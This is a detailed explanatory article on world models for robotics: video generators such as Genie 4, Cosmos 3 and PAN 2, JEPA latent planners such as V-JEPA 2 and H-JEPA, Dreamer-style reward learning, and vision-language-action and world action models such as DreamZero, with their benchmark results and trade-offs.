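Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds*, writes that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for two minutes, "double Genie 3's limit", and Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) quotes the same figure from TechCrunch. DeepMind's product page, however, gives "around a minute of continuous interaction". Two minutes also isn't double the few minutes of interaction published for Genie 3, though it is double Genie 3's one minute of visual memory. The press reports may therefore describe memory, or a different limit from the one users get. One minute is the safer figure for a session, and by that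 measure Genie 4's sessions are shorter than Genie 3's.

Google's Genie 4 world model now works with models from Gemini, the company's general-purpose family. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Gemini Omni, a video generator, helps keep the visuals realistic. Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a user's request into steps, uses incoming frames to check whether each step succeeded, and changes the plan if the user intervenes. In a robotics experiment, the larger Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan and passes it to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation runs.

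Captions are useful for making training footage but complicate prediction. If a caption describes a robot arm soldering two parts together, the video will tend to show a good joint, whether or not the arm's movements would have produced one. For a prediction, the input should specify only those movements.

DeepMind first gave Genie 4 to trusted testers. According to its product page, it is now available to eligible subscribers to Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, and to developers through the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. According to the same page, visual details and hidden objects can drift, especially in longer sessions or after several complex edits. Interactions among several independent agents remain difficult, and Genie 4 cannot reproduce real places exactly. Legible text often appears only if the user's description includes it, and the sound is sometimes inaccurate.

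### Cosmos 3 and PAN 2

Genie is proprietary, so outsiders know little about its design. But NVIDIA released the code and trained parameters of Cosmos 3 in June 2026, along with a detailed report. Cosmos 3 handles language, images, video, sound and actions in one network. It generates language one token at a time and everything else by removing noise.

This design lets Cosmos 3 do several jobs, depending on which tokens it receives clean and which it has to denoise. Given clean actions and noisy future video, it predicts what the actions will do. Given clean video and noisy actions, it infers which movements took place. If both are noisy, it acts as a *world action model*, which predicts future observations and the matching robot actions together.

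Cosmos 3 describes most actions as changes in position and orientation. If T_t is the pose of a robot's hand at time t, the action is T_{t−1}⁻¹T_t, the movement from the previous pose to the current one. A separate number records how far the gripper is open. Cameras, cars and human hands fit a similar format, so first-person video of people at work can serve as action data for robots. The drawback is that the format does not record force. If a robot pushes hard against a jammed drawer and its hand stays still, the recorded movement is zero.

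PAN 2, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, splits the work between two models. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PAN 2*, combine Kimi-K3, an existing language model that also takes in images, with a 29-billion-parameter video generator that they trained from scratch. They write one prediction as:

p(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t) = Σ p_h(ŝ_t | o_t) × p_f(ŝ_{t+1} | ŝ_t, a_t) × p_g(o_{t+1} | ŝ_{t+1})

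The encoder p_h estimates the current state ŝ_t from the observation, p_f predicts the next state, and p_g turns that state into video. The sum runs over the possible states. p_f and p_g correspond to the transition and observation models of a POMDP.

Each state has a written part and a visual part. The user supplies a text instruction and a duration. The language model, Kimi-K3, then writes a timed description of what will happen and how the camera will move, and the video generator fills in shapes, textures and exact motion. In Chen and colleagues' example of a surfer on a wave, the language model writes when the surfer stands up and which way they turn, and the generator produces the movement of the water and the body.

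For a sliding cup, the language model would therefore often determine whether the cup falls, and the generator would show how. This makes the prediction easy to read and check, but the outcome then depends on a language model that may have no good estimate of the table's friction.

Chen and colleagues found that PAN 2 carried out 75.1% of the steps in their test plans correctly, but completed only 34.0% of the plans, the best result among the six models tested. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, a four-step plan would succeed about 32% of the time, so even a modest error rate per step makes most longer plans fail. Without the language model, PAN 2 completed no plans. This shows how much the generator depends on the written descriptions, but not necessarily how much physics the language model has learned, because the generator was trained on descriptions in that format and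 may perform poorly without them.

PAN 2 was trained in four stages. The first used about 700 million clips of up to 20 seconds at 480p, and the second about 93 million at 720p. The third used 3 million carefully selected clips with plenty of motion, and the fourth rewarded videos that scored highly on a model of human judgement. Scores for physical consistency peaked after the second stage, so the later work on visual quality did not improve the physics. The university released the model's parameters and code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to gen-ai.news' *MBZUAI’s IFM Releases PAN 2, an Open 29B World Model* (2026).

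### Explicit 3D scenes and physics engines

World Labs' Marble instead builds a 3D scene, for example from a text prompt, as gen-ai.news' *AMD is acquiring AI company World Labs* (2026) reports.

*Gaussian splatting* is a common way to store a 3D scene. It represents surfaces as many soft, coloured blobs, each with its own position, size and transparency. A program draws the view from any angle by projecting the blobs onto a flat image. The blobs stay in place when the camera turns away, so a cup on the table is still there when it turns back, even an hour later.

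But the scene is static by default. The blobs that make up the cup have no weight, and nothing will fall unless another program moves it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that Genie 3's worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" because the model creates them frame by frame. That is a fair point about movement, but generating a world this way loses the consistency that a stored 3D scene provides automatically.

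A *physics engine* can supply the movement. Engineers write its equations by hand, and it stores the state as a list of quantities such as position, speed and mass. For example, a cup sliding across a table at speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose the cup is moving at one metre per second and is 20 centimetres from the edge. If μ is 0.3, it stops after 17 centimetres and stays on the table. If μ is 0.2, it would need 25 centimetres to stop, so it falls off.

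The physics engine gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can look up every quantity behind it. But somebody has to build the cup and the table as digital objects and measure the friction, and any error in those values makes the answer wrong, however precise it is. A video model needs none of this preparation, but it has to infer the friction from the image and usually provides no way to find out what it inferred. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 163 papers they examined offered a way to query the state of objects or their physical parameters while the model was running. In their view, current world models sample from patterns in their training data rather than solve the equations that govern physical change.

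Developers can combine the approaches. Marble's collision surfaces let a physics engine calculate contacts, but the masses and friction still have to come from another source. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, expects "hybrid world models" in which Gemini writes code and text while Genie simulates the result in real time.

### Gains and costs

The main advantage of generating video is that much more training data is available. PAN 2's first training stage alone could include up to 3.9 million hours of video, compared with the 62 hours of robot data that V-JEPA 2 used. People can also watch the generated clips and spot gross errors, though a slightly wrong friction coefficient is much harder to see.

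Planning with these models takes a lot of computation. A planner that compares 100 candidate movements, with 20 denoising passes for each, has to run a very large network 2,000 times before the robot moves. Distillation reduces the number of passes, and the planner can consider fewer candidates, but a robot reaching for a falling cup has only a fraction of a second to act.

Much of that effort goes into details that don't affect the task. The training loss counts errors across the whole image, and a 60-by-80-pixel cup fills the area of about 5 of the 900 tokens in a 720p frame. A thin film of water under the cup may change only a few pixels but could determine whether the cup stops.

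## How do models that predict abstract states plan actions?

A video generator has to predict the grain of the table and the reflections on the cup along with the cup's motion. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, predicts only an abstract representation of the next frame and never turns it back into a picture. LeCun, then at Meta, proposed the design in 2022. The motive, as Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-JEPA 2*, is that a model can learn to predict the path of a moving object but not the position of each blade of grass in a scene, and training on pixels makes it attempt both.

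A JEPA has no decoder, so its codes, unlike a video generator's, need not hold most of what is visible. In its simplest form, training works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current frame into a code, z_t.
2. A predictor takes z_t and the action, and outputs a guess at the next code, ẑ_{t+1}.
3. The encoder turns the real next frame into its code, z_{t+1}.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to bring the guess closer to the real code.

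Training also changes the encoder, so it can reduce the error by leaving out whatever the predictor keeps getting wrong. Designers hope the encoding will omit the grass but keep the moving object.

### Collapse

This kind of training has a trivial solution. If the encoder outputs (0, 0) for every frame, the predictor only has to output (0, 0), and the error falls to zero. Researchers call this *collapse*. A collapsed model gives the same code to a cup on the table and a cup in pieces on the floor, so it is useless for planning.

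V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse by using a second encoder to supply the target codes. The second encoder's parameters are a slow-moving average of the first's, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the error. This works in practice, although the loss doesn't penalize a constant code.

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, add an explicit penalty called SIGReg. Their loss for one model is:

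L = (1/c) Σ_τ ‖ F(z_{1:τ}, a_{1:τ}) − z_{τ+1} ‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

- F is the predictor. It takes the codes z and actions a up to step τ and predicts the next code.
- c is the number of predictions in a training clip, which is three in most of their experiments.
- Z is the collection of codes in a training batch.
- λ sets the strength of the penalty.

SIGReg draws 1,024 random directions in latent space, projects the codes onto each one, and measures how far the distribution of the projected codes is from a bell curve. If every code is the same, each projection is a single spike and the penalty is large. The penalty is smallest when the codes form a cloud that spreads equally in all directions. In a healthy run, the prediction error levels off above zero, so an error that keeps falling towards zero is a warning sign.

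An encoder's codes can be well spread out and still leave out the robot. DROID, a public collection of robot-arm recordings, has a different scene, lighting and set of objects in each episode, so an encoder can give each scene its own code and ignore the arm. The codes then differ enough between episodes to satisfy SIGReg, and change so little within an episode that they are easy to predict. When this happened, H-JEPA's planning score on DROID was zero. Adding an *inverse-dynamics* loss fixed the problem. It trains a small network to work out the action from two consecutive codes, which the network can't do if the codes leave out the arm.

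### Planning as a search

The planner needs a goal, usually a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal code g, and the planner searches for the actions whose predicted end state is nearest to it:

a* = argmin ‖ ẑ_H − g ‖²

Here ẑ_H is the predicted code after H steps, and "argmin" means the action sequence that makes the distance smallest. V-JEPA 2 measures this distance by adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones.

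Suppose a code has just two numbers, which happen to give a cup's position on the table in units of 10 centimetres. The cup is at (1, 1) and the goal is (4, 5). The planner compares three plans:

| Plan | Predicted codes | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A: push right twice | (1, 1) → (3, 1) → (5, 1) | √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 |
| B: push right, then away | (1, 1) → (3, 1) → (3, 4) | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 |
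| C: push away twice | (1, 1) → (1, 4) → (1, 7) | √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 |

The planner picks plan B, but the robot carries out only the first push before looking again. If the cup has stopped at (2.5, 1) instead of (3, 1), the next search starts from the true position. Engineers call this loop *model-predictive control*. It corrects prediction errors after each action, but an error within a rollout can still make the wrong plan look best.

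A real planner compares far more than three candidates. V-JEPA 2 uses the *cross-entropy method*, which samples hundreds of random action sequences, keeps the ones that end nearest the goal, draws new samples around those, and repeats. H-JEPA uses gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each action would alter the distance to the goal and adjusts the actions to reduce it. Engineers can add other terms to the distance, such as a penalty for moving near a person. LeCun bases his safety claims for such planners on these added terms.

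The distances in the example are meaningful because the codes are positions, but distances between learned codes may not be. A cup behind a glass partition might have almost the same code as a cup at the goal, even though the robot would have to go around the glass to move it there. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) therefore adds a training signal for whether an agent can get from one state to another within a given number of steps.

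### Learning from reward inside the model

An older family of systems trains on reward instead of searching for a goal image. Dreamer, its best-known member, does in latent space what Sutton's Dyna did with a table. It learns to predict the next latent state and the reward, then trains a policy on imagined rollouts to increase the expected total:

E [ Σ_t γᵗ r̂_t ]

Here r̂_t is the predicted reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Dreamer's latent state has a deterministic part, which carries memory forward, and a random part, which represents what the model cannot predict, such as whether a cup is full.

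According to Wang and colleagues, the third version, DreamerV3, trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, and an earlier project called DayDreamer used the method to train a physical robot. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft using only recorded play and practice inside its world model.

DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play board games and Atari games, trains on reward and searches through possible moves before it acts. It predicts only what the search uses: the reward, the value of a position and the moves worth considering. Its abstract state therefore does not have to contain enough information to redraw the board.

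A trained Dreamer policy can act immediately, without searching first, which helps when it has to react quickly, such as when a cup is falling. But someone has to define a reward, and the policy usually needs more training if the goal changes. A JEPA planner can pursue a new goal when given a photograph of it, but it has to search before every action.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, was the first prominent test of JEPA planning on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, without any action data. They hid parts of each clip and trained the model to predict the codes of the hidden parts from the visible ones.

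They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on under 62 hours of video from DROID, along with records of the arm's hand movements. The recordings included both successes and failures, with no labels to distinguish them. The researchers tested the system on the same type of arm in two laboratories that were not in the training data, using one ordinary camera and running ten trials per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that they had also trained on DROID.

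| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but people did part of the planning. For each pick-and-place task, they supplied one image of the arm holding the object, another of the object near its destination, and a third of the final position. The system worked toward the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. The researchers also tried several camera positions until they found one that worked. The model has to infer from the image which way "left" is for the arm, and it makes mistakes when the arm's base is out of view.

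Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, after training it further on DROID. On the same graphics card, choosing each action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos, even though the search with V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many candidates. At those speeds, the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task need about 5 minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2 and 72 minutes with Cosmos. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task.

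V-JEPA 2 is faster because its predictor is much smaller than the seven-billion-parameter Cosmos model and makes each prediction in a single pass, without denoising. It is faster even though it represents a frame of 256 by 256 pixels with about 360,000 numbers, nearly twice as many as the frame's colour values. The comparison used an early version of Cosmos that its developers had not designed for this job, so it provides little evidence about Cosmos 3.

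### Later versions

V-JEPA 2's codes captured local detail poorly. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a training loss that covered only the hidden parts of each clip, so the encoder could use the codes for visible parts to store general information about the scene. Extending the loss to the visible parts cut the error in estimating depth by about 30%, but it also reduced accuracy at recognizing actions from 72.8% to 62.5%. Further changes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

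With V-JEPA 2.1, the robot arm's success at grasping a cup rose from 60% to 70% using the same planner, and to 80% when the planner looked eight steps ahead instead of one. The longer search took 14 seconds per action instead of 3, on a faster graphics card than the 2025 comparison used. Success at picking up and placing the cup stayed at 80%. Each success rate comes from only ten tasks, so a rise from six successes to eight could easily be chance. The remaining failures came mostly from mistimed gripper movements, such as closing too soon or opening slightly on the way. Meta also developed V-JEPA 2.1, and the test reused the original task files, so it was not independent.

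Other researchers are adding JEPA components to policies. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a policy on the frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) uses latent prediction to help train a vision-language-action model. On a real robot arm, this model outperformed two established models, π0 and π0.5, on familiar tasks and when objects were rearranged. It also learned to reopen the gripper and try again after a failed grasp. But it followed instructions less precisely than π0.5 and sometimes picked up the wrong object.

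### H-JEPA: planning at several timescales

Long tasks are hard for a planner that predicts in short steps, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially and prediction errors accumulate. H-JEPA, which LeCun and his co-authors presented in October 2026, stacks several JEPAs. In the simulated tests, the lowest level predicts 5 simulator steps ahead, the second 10, the third 20 and the fourth 40. Planning for a goal 120 steps away therefore takes 24 predictions at the first level but only 6 at the third.

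Each level has its own encoder, which takes the codes from the level below as its input. Actions also become more abstract, with each higher-level action summarizing two actions from the level below in four numbers. Planning then runs from the top down:

1. The top level searches for a sequence of these summary actions that ends near the goal.
2. It passes its first predicted state to the level below as a subgoal.
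3. The lower level searches for actions that lead to this subgoal. To compare the two, it converts its own predictions into the upper level's code.
4. The lowest level outputs motor commands. The robot carries out a few of them, observes the result and plans again.

The clearest gain came in AntMaze, a simulation in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. A single-level JEPA reached the goal in 18% of trials. Success rose to 39% with two levels and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The three-level planner also used less computation than the single-level one.

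H-JEPA changed both the timescale and the code, so Zhang and colleagues ran tests to separate their effects. The higher-level codes kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail of its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. In the lowest-level code, nearly every place far from the goal looked equally distant, so the search had no direction to follow. At higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors. Planning in short steps while using a higher-level code only to measure distance succeeded at most 31% of the time. A planner with several timescales but a single shared code did better than the single-level JEPA. Three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as the three-level version of that planner, so both changes helped in the maze.

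The benefit was smaller in manipulation tasks, where objects and arms move at more similar speeds than a robot's legs and its position in a maze, and the higher levels discarded little information. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, two levels did at least as well as one, but three or four performed poorly, probably because they had too little usable training data. A four-level model needs clips of at least 121 steps, and the average Push-T recording lasts only 125, so it trained on 14% as many transitions as the single-level model. Training on longer recordings would directly test this explanation.

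H-JEPA has not yet controlled a real robot. The researchers tested it on 16 recorded clips from DROID by comparing its planned hand movements with the paths that human operators had taken. A score of 0% means the plan was no better than leaving the arm still, and 100% means it followed the operator's path exactly. Planning with two levels scored higher than planning with one. But the score measures only the hand's position, so a plan could earn 100% without closing the gripper.

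*WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2026) tested 30 H-JEPA models without retraining them. Searching for a plan took up about 97% of the running time on long tasks, and an episode could average 92.5 seconds on a high-end NVIDIA H200 processor. The paper replaced the search with small networks that propose up to 32 plans at once, and the world model picks the best one. The new method ran 9.6 to 18.8 times faster on the long tasks and raised success rates by up to 33 percentage points.

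On Push-T, the original search was better at minimizing the predicted distance from the goal, reaching 16.9 compared with 73.7 for a proposal network trained partly to imitate recorded actions. Yet the search succeeded in only 42% of trials, compared with 48% for the network. Li and colleagues suspect that a thorough search finds actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them, which is known as *model exploitation*. Imitating recorded actions keeps the plans closer to situations the model has learned about.

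*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a JEPA and a policy together. The policy can act directly or propose actions for the world model to compare. Compared with earlier JEPAs, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and planning was 32.3 times faster. In tests that included physical robots, the policy was competitive with established methods for imitating recorded actions.

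### Does reconstructing pixels waste capacity?

LeCun holds that training a world model to reconstruct images is always the wrong objective, because it uses up the model's capacity on lighting and texture. Experiments with distracting backgrounds support him. Dreamer-type models learn their codes mainly by reconstructing images, and *TaskSense* (2026) notes that this encourages them to store whatever is visible. In *Contrastive World Models*, Bonnie Li (2026) removed the decoder and trained the codes to share as much information as possible with features of later frames. Her model matched Dreamer on the standard tasks and did much better than Dreamer when she added distractors or natural video to the background.

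*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared planning with latent predictions to planning with predicted observations, using a simulated point moving on a plane. The observations mixed useful information with irrelevant features and random noise. As the noise increased and the task grew longer, performance fell less with latent predictions. The gap was widest on tasks that needed 25 planning steps.

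*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees that exact pixels should not be the final aim, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a code has lost. If a decoder cannot redraw a cup's handle, the code may not contain it. Low error in latent space does not reveal this kind of loss, and neither does success at a task. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that models can earn good task rewards despite poor latent predictions. In its tests, researchers could usually recover an object's position from the codes with an error of 0–7%, but the error for velocity was 3–22%. The velocity error was typically 2 to 15 times larger in models that learned from images than in models that received the true state. If such an error leads a planner to treat a sliding cup as stationary, it will reach for the wrong place.

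Neither reconstruction nor latent prediction selects for the information that a task requires. Reconstruction favours whatever covers a large area of the image. Latent prediction favours whatever is easy to predict, and on DROID this meant that the learned states represented the room but not the robot. Training on reward comes closer to selecting what matters, but only for the task that the reward describes.

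Some of the best results combine pixel prediction with latent prediction. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues at Apple first train an encoder to predict pixels, then freeze it and use its codes as targets for a second encoder. The fixed targets remove the need for a slow-moving average of the encoder's weights, and the second encoder outperformed V-JEPA 2's on video-recognition benchmarks. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) studies models that generate video. Among codes that could rebuild images equally well, those also trained with latent prediction gave better video on most measures, especially when the generator had only two denoising steps.

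## How do multimodal models turn sight and language into robot actions?

A JEPA planner needs a photograph of the goal and several seconds of search before each action, but the owner of a household robot would rather say "put the cup in the sink" and have it start moving right away. Engineers have three main ways to build such a robot. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into movements. A *world action model* (WAM) predicts a video of the task together with the movements. In the third approach, a general AI agent, of the kind that writes software, writes a program that controls the robot.

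### What each input contributes

| Input | What it can tell a robot | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Which object is the cup and where it appears in the picture | The cup's weight, and often its distance |
| Depth or 3D geometry | How far away and how large the cup is | Its weight and how slippery it is |
| Language | What the owner wants | How to move |
| Joint positions | Where the robot's own hand is, even if the cup hides it | Where anything else is |
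| Touch and force | Whether the fingers have made contact, and whether the cup is slipping | Anything out of reach |
| Sound | Whether the tap is running or the cup has cracked | Usually the exact place |

Robot models usually take camera images, language and joint positions as inputs. Runway, a company known for video generators, lists camera observations, the robot's state and a task as the inputs to its robot model, Praxis-1. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three inputs for DreamZero, a world action model from NVIDIA. Joint positions matter because moving the hand 10 centimetres to the left takes different motor commands when the arm is stretched out than when it is folded.

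A single image doesn't determine distance, since a small cup nearby can look the same as a large one further away. Some robots measure distance with a depth camera. *ZERITH V2.5* (Han, Ruby and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the geometry from ordinary images. It passes each camera view through a separate network that extracts 3D features, and gives the policy a coarse seven-by-seven grid of these features for each view.

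Language instructions also leave out many details. "Put the cup in the sink" doesn't specify whether the cup should stand upright or what to do with the coffee in it. In *Zero-WAM*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore used a video of a person doing the task as the instruction. Few recordings pair a person and a robot doing the same thing, so they used image and video generators to make 74,200 human videos from existing robot recordings.

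Zero-WAM could still ignore the human video during training, because the robot's recent motion and the text were often enough to predict what came next. To prevent this, the researchers also trained it to predict several later stretches of the task. On seven simulated tasks not included in its training, Zero-WAM succeeded in 47.0% of trials, 29.5 percentage points more than the best earlier model of its type.

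### VLAs: actions as words, or out of noise

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text what cups and sinks look like. Developers then train it on recordings of robots, many of them made by *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Hong and Ren (2026), in *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation*, describe how one well-known VLA, OpenVLA, produces a movement:

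1. Two vision encoders divide the camera image into 256 patches and describe each patch with a total of 2,176 numbers.
2. A small network converts each description into 4,096 numbers, the size of the code that the language model uses for a word.
3. The program inserts the 256 image codes just before the words of the instruction.
4. Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, outputs seven *action tokens*, one after another.
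5. A fixed procedure converts the tokens into seven numbers, which go to the robot's controller.

In symbols, with o for the image, c for the instruction and s₁ to s₇ for the tokens:

p(s₁, …, s₇ | o, c) = Πⱼ p(sⱼ | o, c, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁)

OpenVLA generates an action the way a chatbot generates a sentence, one token at a time, except that the tokens stand for movements. Each action has seven numbers. Three usually describe a change in the hand's position, three a rotation, and one the gripper. Each token sets one number by selecting a step on a fixed scale. If 256 steps cover a range of 10 centimetres, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. OpenVLA uses only the current image, so it can't tell a sliding cup from one at rest.

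The main alternative is to generate movements with flow matching, the method many video generators use to generate frames. In π0, which Physical Intelligence introduced in October 2024, a second network called an action expert starts from random numbers and refines them into a short sequence of movements. A sequence of 16 steps with seven numbers each would contain 112 numbers, which the network refines together. Generating them as separate tokens would take 112 passes through a language model. More efficient encodings reduce the number of passes, and some models use both methods. According to Hong and Ren, π0.5 trains first on tokens and gains its action expert later.

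Both methods learn a range of possible movements instead of an average. If half the people in the recordings moved the cup to the left of a kettle and half moved it to the right, the average of the two paths would go through the kettle.

A VLA's knowledge of language and objects doesn't extend to movement. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a VLA can carry out the command "move coke can to Taylor Swift" because it recognizes the singer's picture from its earlier training and has learned from robot data how to move a can. But it will fail to untie a shoelace if the robot data never included that skill.

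### A slower model above the VLA

Putting a cup in a sink full of plates takes several steps. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides such a job between two models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces the movements and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that plans the steps and tracks progress. The reasoning model might instruct the VLA to move a plate, check the camera feed, and then instruct it to pick up the cup. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, add that the reasoning model can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

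This arrangement depends on detecting when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 by having it sort video frames into five levels of progress, from just started to nearly done. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. At 50 millilitres a second, that error amounts to 48 millilitres of coffee, enough to overflow a nearly full cup.

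Parada reports that the VLA can now control a whole humanoid robot. In one demonstration, Apptronik's Apollo 2 walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a bin on a low shelf. The same robot uses a five-fingered hand to tie knots and seal a plastic bag. The announcement gives no success rates for these tasks, and Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

Physical Intelligence has published more about reliability. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7, a model from April 2026, matched the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It also folded T-shirts with an industrial robot in 80% of trials, although the company had no folding data for that robot. Experienced operators did about as well on their first attempt at controlling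 the robot remotely. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes "first signs" that the model can recombine skills from different tasks, for example to use an unfamiliar kitchen appliance.

Most customers will still need to adapt such a model to their own machines. Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models over the internet in October 2026. A customer uploads demonstrations, trains the model further on them, tests it on the robot, and uses the failures to decide what to record next. One robot maker, Almond, repeated this loop for four days to get a robot to smooth the edges of parts for its own assembly. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) also mentions that some customers had network problems, a risk for any robot whose policy runs in a distant data centre. Google DeepMind offers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. Parada writes that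 it can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

### DreamZero: predicting the video and the movement together

A WAM starts from a video generator instead of a vision-language model, in the hope of needing less robot data. DreamZero, which NVIDIA presented in February 2026, builds on Wan2.1, an existing video generator with 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues write its task as:

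p(video, actions | past, c, q) = p(video | past, c, q) × p(actions | past, video, q)

- "past" is the recent camera frames, and "video" is the frames the model predicts next.
- c is the instruction, and q is the robot's current joint positions.

The first factor predicts a video of the robot carrying out the instruction. The second, inverse dynamics, here infers the robot's movements from that video. The instruction appears only in the first factor. Once the predicted video shows the hand lowering the cup into the sink, the robot can work out how to move its joints without the words.

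DreamZero computes the two factors together, using one network to remove noise from both the future frames and the movements. Ye and colleagues expect this to keep them better aligned. But separating the factors is useful in practice. *OpenWAM* tests a version with a separate inverse-dynamics model. When researchers adapted only the video predictor to new simulated tasks, the system succeeded in 94.0% of trials, about the same as a policy tuned on each task (93.0%). With an inverse-dynamics model that took in the full context, success was only 47.0%, possibly because a model with more context can learn to infer the task rather than derive the movement from the video.

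DreamZero predicts a single future in which the robot follows the instruction, whereas a JEPA planner compares the predicted results of different movements. Skipping this search saves time, but it also means DreamZero doesn't check whether a different grip would be safer.

To put a cup in the sink, DreamZero repeats the following loop:

1. It takes in up to 6.6 seconds of recent video, the instruction and the joint positions.
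2. It generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and the matching movements, 48 of them for a two-armed robot.
3. The robot carries out these movements while the network works on the next prediction.
4. Real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the network's memory.

The last step stops errors from accumulating over a long rollout. If the predicted video shows a firm grip but the real cup slips, the next prediction starts from the slipped cup. Errors can still build up within a single prediction.

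### DreamZero against VLAs

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on the two-armed AgiBot G1 and the single-armed Franka. For the AgiBot, all the models trained on the same set of about 500 hours of teleoperation from 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. For the Franka, DreamZero trained on the public DROID recordings. The tests took place in new surroundings with new objects. Each AgiBot model had 80 trials on ten familiar tasks and 80 on ten new ones, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. The *progress* score gives partial credit for an unfinished task.

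| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks: average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks: average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, new tasks: average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, new tasks: complete success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

On the AgiBot, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLA, even though the VLAs in the table had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. VLAs without that earlier training made less than 1% progress on the new tasks. On the Franka, DreamZero's advantage was smaller, with about one and a half times as much progress as the best VLA. It succeeded completely in only 9 of 40 trials there, compared with 5 of 40 for the best VLA.

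Partial credit may overstate how well the VLAs did. Ye and colleagues saw them reach for an object and try to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earns some credit on many tasks. But the training data may have favoured DreamZero, because the researchers deliberately recorded varied activities instead of many repetitions of each task, and VLAs usually learn from repetition. DreamZero itself did worse with 500 hours of repetitive data, making 33% progress on simple tasks compared with 50% with varied data. Training the VLAs on the repetitive data too would show how much of the gap between the models comes from the choice of recordings. When all the models received a further 12 to 40 hours of demonstrations for a specific task, DreamZero was about level with the VLAs at folding shirts and clearing tables, and better only at packing fruit.

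Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video, and the robot then accurately carried out what the video showed. Ye and colleagues conclude that improving the video generator would directly improve the robot's performance. In a smaller experiment, a 14-billion-parameter version made 50% progress on simple tasks, compared with 21% for a 5-billion-parameter version whose videos contained more errors.

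### Speed and new bodies

DreamZero initially took 5.7 seconds to generate each sequence of movements. Ye and colleagues cut this to about 150 milliseconds, or roughly seven updates a second. They used two high-end NVIDIA GB200 chips, reused earlier calculations, lowered numerical precision and reduced the number of denoising passes to one. A cup that falls from a 90-centimetre table hits the floor in about 430 milliseconds, so a single update takes about a third of the time available to catch it.

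A single pass normally leaves the video too noisy to read the movements from. On a table-clearing task, cutting the passes from four to one reduced progress from 83% to 52%. DreamZero-Flash, a version that learns to predict clean movements from video that is still noisy, reached 74% with one pass. The four-pass version takes about 350 milliseconds, or roughly three updates a second (3 Hz), while current VLAs can run at more than 20 Hz on consumer graphics cards.

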